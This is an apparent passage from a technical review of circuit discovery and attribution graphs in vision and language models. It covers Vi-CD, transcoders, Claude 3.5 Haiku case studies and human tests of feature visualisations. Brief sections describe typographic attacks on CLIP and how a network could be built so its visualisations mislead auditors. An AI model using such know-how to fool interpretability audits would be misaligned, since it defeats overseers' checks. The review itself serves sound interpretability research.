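| Kowal and colleagues | Directions | Consistency of a gradient's sign | A class | One |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Channels | Activation times gradient | A few images | One |
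| *Granular Concept Circuits* | Channels or neurons | Fall after switching a unit off | One or more images | One or more |

### When a response saturates

Gradients describe very small changes, so they can be misleading when a unit has reached its maximum. For example, a unit's output might equal its input up to 6 and then stay at 6. On a photograph of a zebra, a stripe unit sends it 8 and other units send it a total of 2, so its input is 10 and its output is 6. If someone edits the zebra out, the stripe unit sends only 1, while the other units still send 2.

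Activation patching measures the edge by running the network on the original photograph but replacing the 8 with the 1 from the edited photograph. The unit's input falls to 3 and its output falls from 6 to 3, so the edge has an effect of 3. A gradient-based method instead multiplies the difference between 8 and 1 by the slope of the unit's response.

| Method | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
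| Gradient on the original photograph | (8 − 1) × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the edited photograph | (8 − 1) × 1 | 7 |
| Average gradient between the two | (8 − 1) × 3/7 | 3 |
| Activation patching | 6 − 3 | 3 |

On the original photograph, the unit is already at its maximum, so the slope is 0 and the edge disappears from the graph. On the edited photograph, the slope is 1 and the estimate is more than twice the true effect. Averaging the slope between the two inputs gives the true effect, because the slope is 1 as the input rises from 3 to 6 and 0 as it rises from 6 to 10. In practice, researchers calculate the average from a few points and usually vary the whole input at once, so some error remains.

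*Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) describes attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, as a faster alternative to activation patching. Attribution patching scores every edge in a network at once, while activation patching has to test the edges one by one.

### Editing the object out of the photograph

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) applies activation patching to vision transformers despite this drawback. Its method, Vi-CD, uses attention heads and MLPs as nodes. For each image patch, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between patches, MLPs (small fully connected networks) process each patch separately, and both add their results to the stream. Any node can therefore affect any later node, not just those in the next layer. An edge in Vi-CD represents what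 one node contributes to the input of another.

Patching needs two versions of each photograph, so Żukowska and colleagues used a dataset in which software had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. For example, the edited version of a zebra photograph shows grassland without a zebra. They chose this over blanking out the zebra because an unnatural image might disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the zebra's absence.

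For a candidate graph, the input to unit $v$ is

$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of unit $u$ on the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its contribution on the edited one. The value $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the graph and 0 if it isn't. Vi-CD starts with all the edges and tests them one after another. It replaces an edge's contribution with the one from the edited photographs, and if the class score hardly changes, it leaves the replacement in place and moves on. The remaining edges are those that carry information about the zebra.

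Vi-CD reduces the number of tests by treating all the attention heads in a layer as a single receiver, but keeps each head as a separate sender. The transformer ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so this leaves about 2,000 possible edges.

On ViT-B, the graphs kept about 200 of these edges, fewer than 10%, and still recognised their classes almost perfectly. EAP-IG, which averages gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. EAP, which uses a single gradient, did little better than removing edges at random. The results were similar for OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Saturation may explain part of the difference. Vi-CD also has the advantage of testing each edge after removing earlier ones, while the gradient methods score all the edges in the intact network.

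These accuracies were measured only on photographs of the class itself, so a graph that always produced the answer "zebra" would also score perfectly. Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence that the graphs don't work this way. They combined the graphs of two classes and found that the combined graph could distinguish the two classes without further training.

The edited photograph also determines what the graph can show. If the edit removes the zebra but leaves the grass, edges carrying information about grass have the same values in both versions, so Vi-CD will usually drop them. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted graphs of how the model recognises the object and not its surroundings. But if the model uses grass as evidence for zebras, the graph won't show it.

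For the same reason, a Vi-CD graph for "tench" might leave out the hands. If the editing software removes only the fish, an angler's fingers may remain in both versions of the image. To find out whether the model relies on hands, researchers could edit out the hands and leave the fish. The two graphs could differ considerably and both be correct, because each measures the effect of removing a different object.

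### Testing the graphs on misleading text

Models such as CLIP, which inspired OpenCLIP, can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone sticks an "iPod" label on it. This attack is a useful test of a graph, because if the graph's units carry the effect of the text, changing them should stop the attack without doing much harm to the rest of the model.

Rajaram and colleagues tried this with photographs of red and green traffic lights that had the wrong colour written on them. CLIP got 3% of these right. It got 87% right after they removed the channels found with text images, which cut 6% of the connections in one layer.

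Żukowska and colleagues found the graphs for 13 misleading words by comparing photographs with and without the text. They then calculated the average change that the text caused in each sender's output and subtracted activation in that direction. The table shows the results for OpenCLIP.

| Type of text | Attacks that succeeded | After the change | Accuracy on clean photographs | After the change |
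|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Text around the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

The same change applied to random edges was much less effective, so the graphs had identified places where the text affects the model. However, the researchers changed the output of each sender, which may affect any later unit. The result therefore supports the choice of senders more than the choice of individual edges.

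In a second experiment, OpenCLIP wrongly matched harmless photographs with captions that had weapon words added 11.7% of the time. Changing the units in the graphs for "rifle", "assault rifle" or "revolver" lowered this to about 5%, while changing random units instead lowered it to about 9%. The random comparison matters because it shows that almost half of the improvement would have happened without using the graphs to choose the units.

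### How much a graph depends on the photographs

Żukowska and colleagues built 20 graphs for each of ten classes, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. Two graphs of the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6–0.8. Two 200-edge graphs with a similarity of 0.7 share about 165 edges. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the graphs for their class, and edges from attention heads were the least stable. Larger samples gave more consistent graphs.

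Redundancy can produce such differences. For example, the unit whose output stops at 6 might have only two inputs, a stripe unit and a head-shape unit, each sending it 8 on the original photograph and 1 on the edited one. If Vi-CD tests the stripe unit's edge first, replacing that 8 with 1 lowers the total input from 16 to 9. The output stays at 6, so Vi-CD drops the edge. Replacing the head-shape unit's 8 then lowers the input to 2 and the output by 4, so Vi-CD keeps that edge. If it had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the stripe unit's edge instead. In real graphs, small differences between samples can also change which edges are kept, by moving an edge's effect just above or below the threshold. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that it may be better to think of a range of plausible graphs than of one correct graph.

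They cite the certified circuits of Anani and colleagues, which keep only what a search finds in nearly all random subsets of the photographs. With a deletion probability of $p$ and a required share of runs $\tau$, the guarantee of stability covers

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one photograph. The brackets mean rounding down. For most of their image experiments, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only a single change. Deleting 99% of the photographs in each run would raise this to 59, but only about 13 photographs of a typical ImageNet class would then remain for each search.

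In the graph for "digital watch" in ResNet-101, the method kept channels for watch faces and dials and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. This made the subnetwork 26% more accurate and 34% smaller. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, the smaller graph omits part of the explanation.

On a set of photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time, ordinary subnetworks 60% and certified subnetworks 94%. As with Vi-CD, though, the subnetworks' accuracy was measured only on photographs of their own class.

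### What measuring effects costs

Summit covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes in under a day on eight GPUs. Kowal and colleagues needed 15 minutes on one GPU for a graph of four layers and 36 hours for a graph of every layer. At those rates, 1,000 classes would take about ten days with four layers and four years with every layer.

Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once. With about 2,000 edges and 128 photographs, this takes over 250,000 runs through the later part of the model for each class. Żukowska and colleagues call this a practical limitation and leave the largest transformers to future work. Certifying the graphs would take even more computation. Anani and colleagues repeat the search on 1,000 random subsets but need only 2.4 times the original computing time, because they can save and reuse the results for each photograph. Vi-CD probably can't benefit as much, since the result of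 each test depends on which edges it has already dropped.

Vi-CD's graphs are also difficult to interpret. A single MLP in ViT-B has 3,072 neurons, so knowing that one MLP affects another reveals little about what passes between them. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking for the most interpretable neurons within each edge. Another option is to use learned features as nodes, as in the prompt attribution graphs for language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images, which takes 20 minutes on one GPU for a simple question. *DifFRACT* (2026) does it for image generators, and its typical graph has 900–1,000 nodes before pruning.

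## Attribution graphs for single outputs of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, so the next token is analogous to the class in an image classifier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build a prompt attribution graph for one such token.

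### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

The MLPs are the hardest part of a language model to trace. An interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a graph of everything inside an MLP is too large to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to predict an MLP's output from its input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Each unit is a feature, with encoder weights that determine what activates it and decoder weights that determine what it adds to the output.

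Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with 235 active per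 token on average.

Cross-layer features shorten the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features of the first layer.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's output produces a replacement model. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. A model that gives a different answer half the time can't be used to explain the original's answers, so they correct it separately for each prompt.

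First, they add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction. Second, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Third, they freeze the numbers by which the model divides its activations to normalise them. With these values fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

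### Edges that add up

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token position, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The virtual weight includes every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not routes through other features. Leaving aside constants, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before JumpReLU.

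As a made-up example, the graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas has three features. The "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and the "capital" feature has an activation of 3. Both feed into a "say Austin" feature, which raises the logit of "Austin".

| Source | Target | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | say Austin | 5 × 0.8 | 4 |
| capital | say Austin | 3 × 1 | 3 |
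| Error node | say Austin | | −1 |
| say Austin | Logit of "Austin" | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Texas | Logit of "Austin" | 5 × 0.2 | 1 |
| Error node | Logit of "Austin" | | 1 |

The input to "say Austin" is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. If its threshold is 2.5, its activation is also 6, and the logit is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Texas contributes 1 directly and 4 × 0.5 = 2 through "say Austin", or 3 in total.

Ablating Texas would nevertheless lower the logit by 4. Without Texas, the input to "say Austin" would be 2, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off. The edges exactly account for the logit on this prompt, but they predict the effect of a change only if the same features stay active.

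Error nodes have no incoming edges, and nobody can label them. They show how much of a target's input the features don't account for, information that Summit's graphs lack.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target. In the example, "say Austin" gets 4/8 = 50% of its input from Texas, and the logit gets 60% from "say Austin" and 20% directly from Texas. The influence of Texas on the logit is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If $A$ now stands for the table of these shares, adding up paths of every length gives

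$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Like Summit's PageRank, this method considers whole paths, but it traces them back from the output. A highly active feature that doesn't lead to the chosen token gets zero influence. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so pruning treats a feature that lowers the logit the same as one that raises it.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. On one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

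Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from error nodes. In the example, if Texas and "capital" get all their input from tokens, Texas contributes 0.5 and "capital" contributes 0.6 × 3/8 = 0.225, so the score is 0.725. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. Because it counts only direct input, errors don't build up along a path.

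For one representative graph of the research model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Per-layer transcoders gave almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain the lower replacement score. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps leaves 0.60, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps leaves 0.40, both close to the reported scores.

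### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also had a direct path from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

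To test this, they changed groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They then took the California features from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

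The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence because the original model produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original, so the test is partly independent of the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects.

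Other parts of the test are weaker. To change the output, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values rather than to zero, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. With attention frozen, some direct effects between features are bound to match the graph because both come from the same weights, so results further along the path, especially the final answer, are more informative. The swap shows that the model can use a state to choose a capital, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

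### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes, and add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Frozen attention causes many of the failures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because of a feature for text after "(B)", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

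Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When the prompt was a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. On ordinary text, the reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

A third problem is that the graphs include only active features. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "unable to answer" features are off, but by default the graph leaves them out. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them.

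In broader tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation did, which fits what Rajaram and colleagues found for image channels. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) and diverged considerably over further layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

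Several groups have since built their own versions, which have reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of 0.95 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how little of the influence comes from error nodes, not whether the features match the original model's mechanism.

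### The right output by the wrong route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. The original was a small network that calculated the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained transcoders on random lists, but in one experiment made 5% of the examples the same list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network didn't treat the list specially. Using this feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

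Olah suggests a possible remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Training with this added target removed the memorised feature in the toy example. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

Training gives cross-layer transcoders an additional incentive to skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this with a two-layer network built to check whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer compares each pair, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly,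 so its graph left out the second step.

The penalty on active features encourages this, because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder weights. If the weights have length 3 for one layer and 4 for another, their combined length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, not 7. Activating a second feature in the later layer instead would often increase the penalty more.

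When Lange and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2, a language model from Google, nearly all the contributions to the most likely token came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. Lange and colleagues call this indirect evidence because the true mechanism in Gemma is unknown. Still, the shorter paths that improve the replacement score may partly come from skipping steps the model takes.

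Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether transcoders are needed at all. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features were nearly copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output weights. For all but one of the transcoders, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs, stayed closer to their random starting values and didn't match the MLP's Jacobian. So the late part of a graph may contain many nodes that correspond to something in the model and many that depend on the transcoder's training run.

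They also kept only the most active neurons and added a simple trained correction. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than models with transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders still have an advantage for specific concepts. For about 76% of 1,500 common word pairs, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing that pair, while almost none of the selected neurons did. Neurons were also harder to interpret at lower activations.

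### Models that read or generate images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which converts an image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer on text and images. For the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, they suppressed the features for Mars and activated those found with a picture of Earth, and the output changed to Earth. The Mars graph also contained a feature for space shuttles, although the picture showed no shuttle.

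This result is much weaker evidence than the similar-looking change from Austin to Sacramento, because the researchers intervened on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. It shows that this replacement model works as its graph indicates, but not that Gemma itself does. The paper also has no quantitative evaluation of its graphs.

Replacing all of a vision model's layers may be especially difficult. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer stayed close to its normal accuracy with transcoders in its last layers, but was less accurate when transcoders replaced every layer for all image patches.

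*DifFRACT* applies the method to FLUX.1, which generates an image from noise in several steps. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and step, not a whole image. The same feature can be active at many of the image's 1,024 positions, so the raw graphs for image features have a median of 10,356 nodes. Merging each feature's nodes across positions reduces the number of nodes about tenfold, and pruning then removes more than half of the rest. In the pruned graphs for image features, 46% of the target feature's input comes from other features and 30% from error nodes.

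The researchers used the graphs to correct colours in generated images. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph of a feature for red, features that associate stop signs with red outweighed those for white. The researchers suppressed either the red feature alone or the red feature and three others on eight such prompts, with 30 images each. An annotator who didn't know which change had been made judged the results.

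| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three chosen from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph was not significantly better than co-activation at producing the right colour, but it damaged the object less often. So simple activation statistics can find much of what matters here, and the graph mainly improves the choice.

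Negative edges were useful in another experiment. The graph for a cat feature included a feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses cats. Weakening only the dog features turned a dog into a cat in one of 36 images, and inverting only the suppressor never did. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13. The combined test used different intervention strengths from the separate tests, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

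### How prompt graphs differ from class graphs

| | Summit's class graph | Prompt graph |
|---|---|---|
| Input | About 1,280 photographs | One prompt |
| Output | A class, used only to choose the photographs | The logit of a token |
| Nodes | Channels | Features at a position, tokens, error nodes and logits |
| Edges | Number of photographs on which a channel was a top input | Activation times virtual weight |
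| Suppression | Almost never visible | Negative edges, but only to active features |
| Unexplained input | Not shown | Error nodes |
| Extra training | None | A transcoder |

For a tench photograph that includes hands, a graph in the style of *Circuit Tracing* could show, for example, that a hand feature added 2 to the tench score and a scale feature added 5. Summit's graph covers the whole class but can't show how much each feature added to the score for a single photograph.

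### Combining graphs from many prompts

Features are often too specific for prompt graphs to be averaged usefully over many inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse, because their features were more specialised.

Virtual weights that don't go through attention are the same on every prompt, so another option is to use them directly. However, with millions of features, many pairs have large weights by accident although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight $V_{ij}$ by the source's average activation, counting it as zero whenever the target is inactive:

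$$V_{ij}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

If the weight is 2, the target is active on a tenth of tokens, and the source has an activation of 5 on those tokens, the result is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. If the two are never active together, the result is 0. This removes accidental connections but also real suppression, because a feature with a weight of −10 that always keeps its target inactive also gets a value of 0.

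The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most classes of outputs have no such complete list of inputs. When the researchers included only features active on at least ten of the addition prompts, most connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5.

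*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pooled graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity. Each graph traced the output of a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6–21 times as often as a random feature, while other parts of the graphs varied. This suggests that graphs for the same concept share a core set of features, although a random feature is a weak baseline because most features are rarely active.

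Counting shared features could also leave out the most interesting step. Suppose someone merges 50 graphs, one for the capital of each US state. Features for saying a capital might appear in all 50, but the Texas features might appear in only one, so a Summit-style count would discard them. The merged graph needs a node for "the state", with different features on each prompt. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of this by sorting the units from a set of state-capital prompts into 64 groups, based on which inputs affect them and which outputs they affect. Researchers could test a merged node on states that weren't used to build the graph, by swapping one state's features for another's, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

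## How much expertise it takes to read the graphs

Reading an attribution graph involves many decisions, like whether features for Texas and features for California belong in one node called "the state". Some take knowledge of the subject, such as what a tench looks like, and others take knowledge of machine learning.

| Judgement | Example | Knowledge it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a node | Deciding that a channel responds to fur and not to dogs | Subject matter |
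| Grouping nodes | Putting several dog-face channels in one node | Subject matter, plus machine learning to know what merging does to the edges |
| Noticing the unexpected | Finding hands in the graph for "tench" | Subject matter |
| Choosing thresholds | Keeping 80% or 95% of the influence | Machine learning |

Subject knowledge matters more when the images are specialised. The need for it is easy to overlook with ImageNet, because most people can recognise dogs and cars. But a machine-learning researcher studying a chest X-ray classifier might be unable to name a node that a radiologist would recognise at once.

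Grouping features mostly means comparing pictures, but it also changes the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adds up the edges of the features it merges. If one feature adds 4 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 3, the merged node has an edge of 1, and the reader can no longer see either effect.

Depending on the thresholds, a reader may have to read a few dozen nodes or a few hundred for the same prompt. A tool's creators often choose such settings before anyone else uses it. Park and colleagues, for example, chose one of NeuroCartography's settings for grouping channels because it produced groups whose image patches looked coherent.

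Readers don't need to know machine learning to notice the hands in the tench graph, since anyone who knows that a tench is a fish can see that fingers are out of place. But they could still draw the wrong conclusion unless they know that Summit's counts don't show whether the network uses the hands.

### Whether people can tell what a channel responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn about a channel from images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. The images were either synthesised or real photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel.

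The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with real photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without pictures, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on 64% of trials with synthesised images and 84% with photographs.

A second experiment with 23 people compared experts, who were familiar with convolutional networks or feature visualisation, with lay participants. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result is plausible, because knowing how a convolution works doesn't help much with matching pictures, which is what the task requires.

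When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthesised image. Summit's graphs show one synthesised image per node until the user points at the node, so a reader who skims the graph is relying on the least informative of these options.

The pictures in publications don't seem unusually easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on channels researchers picked for being interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

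However, the test was easy in another way, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses. It also measured whether participants could predict those responses, not whether they could name what the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and couldn't explain how they did it. People may be able to match images by overall resemblance without being able to name the relevant feature.

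### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose a channel's dataset examples all show hands holding fish. The channel might respond to the hands, the fish, or only both together, and the reader has to decide which before naming it. A reader who understands the channel should be able to predict how the channel will respond when someone covers the hands.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this kind of prediction. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Fifty crowd workers in each of five conditions then had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The conditions differed in the pictures that the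 workers saw beforehand.

| Pictures of the channel | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66–67% |

The pictures helped only a little. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on 34% of trials with synthesised images and on 20% without any pictures. Simple rules that ignore the channel were correct almost as often as people with the images were. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object was correct on 63% of trials, as was always choosing the copy in which it hides an area with less contrast.

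Expertise made little difference here either. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did the same trials and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Their scores are probably close to the best anyone could do with these pictures.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa never exceeded 0.40, which corresponds to agreeing on 70% of trials if two people choose each side equally often. Participants who saw synthesised images agreed relatively little with one another. Two readers of the same graph may therefore understand a node quite differently, even if both have studied its pictures.

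Results varied a lot between channels. Participants found one channel easy, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but did worse than chance on another. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The squares were a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, so people might do better with more precise changes.

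These two experiments support different uses of a node's label. A label such as "fish held by people" can be good enough to predict which photographs will activate the channel, but it is much weaker evidence about which part of the photograph activates it. A reader needs to know which part does so to say whether the network is detecting hands.

Using a newer or larger classifier may not make the nodes easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared many vision models in similar experiments and found that none of the larger models, larger datasets, architectures or training schemes it examined made individual units more interpretable. It assumed that each feature corresponds to a single unit, so the result doesn't apply to the learned features of prompt graphs.

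### Pictures that mislead

Feature visualisations can be incomplete, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that they can also be made to mislead. This is possible because synthesised images look unlike any photograph, so a network can treat the two differently. For example, someone could add units that detect the textures typical of synthesised images and use them to switch a channel's input. The channel would then respond to dog faces in photographs, but its visualisation would show a flower.

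An expert who looked only at that image would call the channel a flower detector, just as a beginner would. To discover the deception, a reader has to check the channel on real photographs, such as Summit's dataset examples, which would show dogs in this case. A large mismatch between the two kinds of picture should make a reader suspicious of the label.

Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so this is no reason to think InceptionV1's pictures are deceptive. The possibility matters more when a model's supplier has something to hide, such as a shortcut an auditor would object to.

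### Recognising which channels belong together

Park and colleagues ran the largest human evaluation of any graph tool discussed here. They showed 244 crowd workers image patches for six InceptionV1 channels at a time and asked them to select the channels that belonged together. Usually five of the six came from one group and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. About half of these groups came from NeuroCartography, and the researchers had picked the other half by hand. In 14% of the 99 sets, all six channels were chosen at random.

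The workers knew that a set might contain three to five related channels or none. They wrongly included the intruder in 11.8% of cases for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for the hand-picked groups. NeuroCartography's groups therefore made sense to most people, but the hand-picked groups were clearer.

In the random sets, workers wrongly selected 30.6% of the channels, or an average of 1.8 out of six. If workers who saw a group typically selected four channels, then workers saw a group in nearly half of the random sets. Someone reading an attribution graph could easily make the same mistake, because they have several rows of pictures to compare and expect them to be related.

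Park and colleagues also calculated the probability that more workers selected a randomly chosen member than a randomly chosen intruder. It was 0.91 for NeuroCartography and 0.97 for the hand-picked groups. A value of 0.5 would mean that the workers couldn't tell members from intruders.

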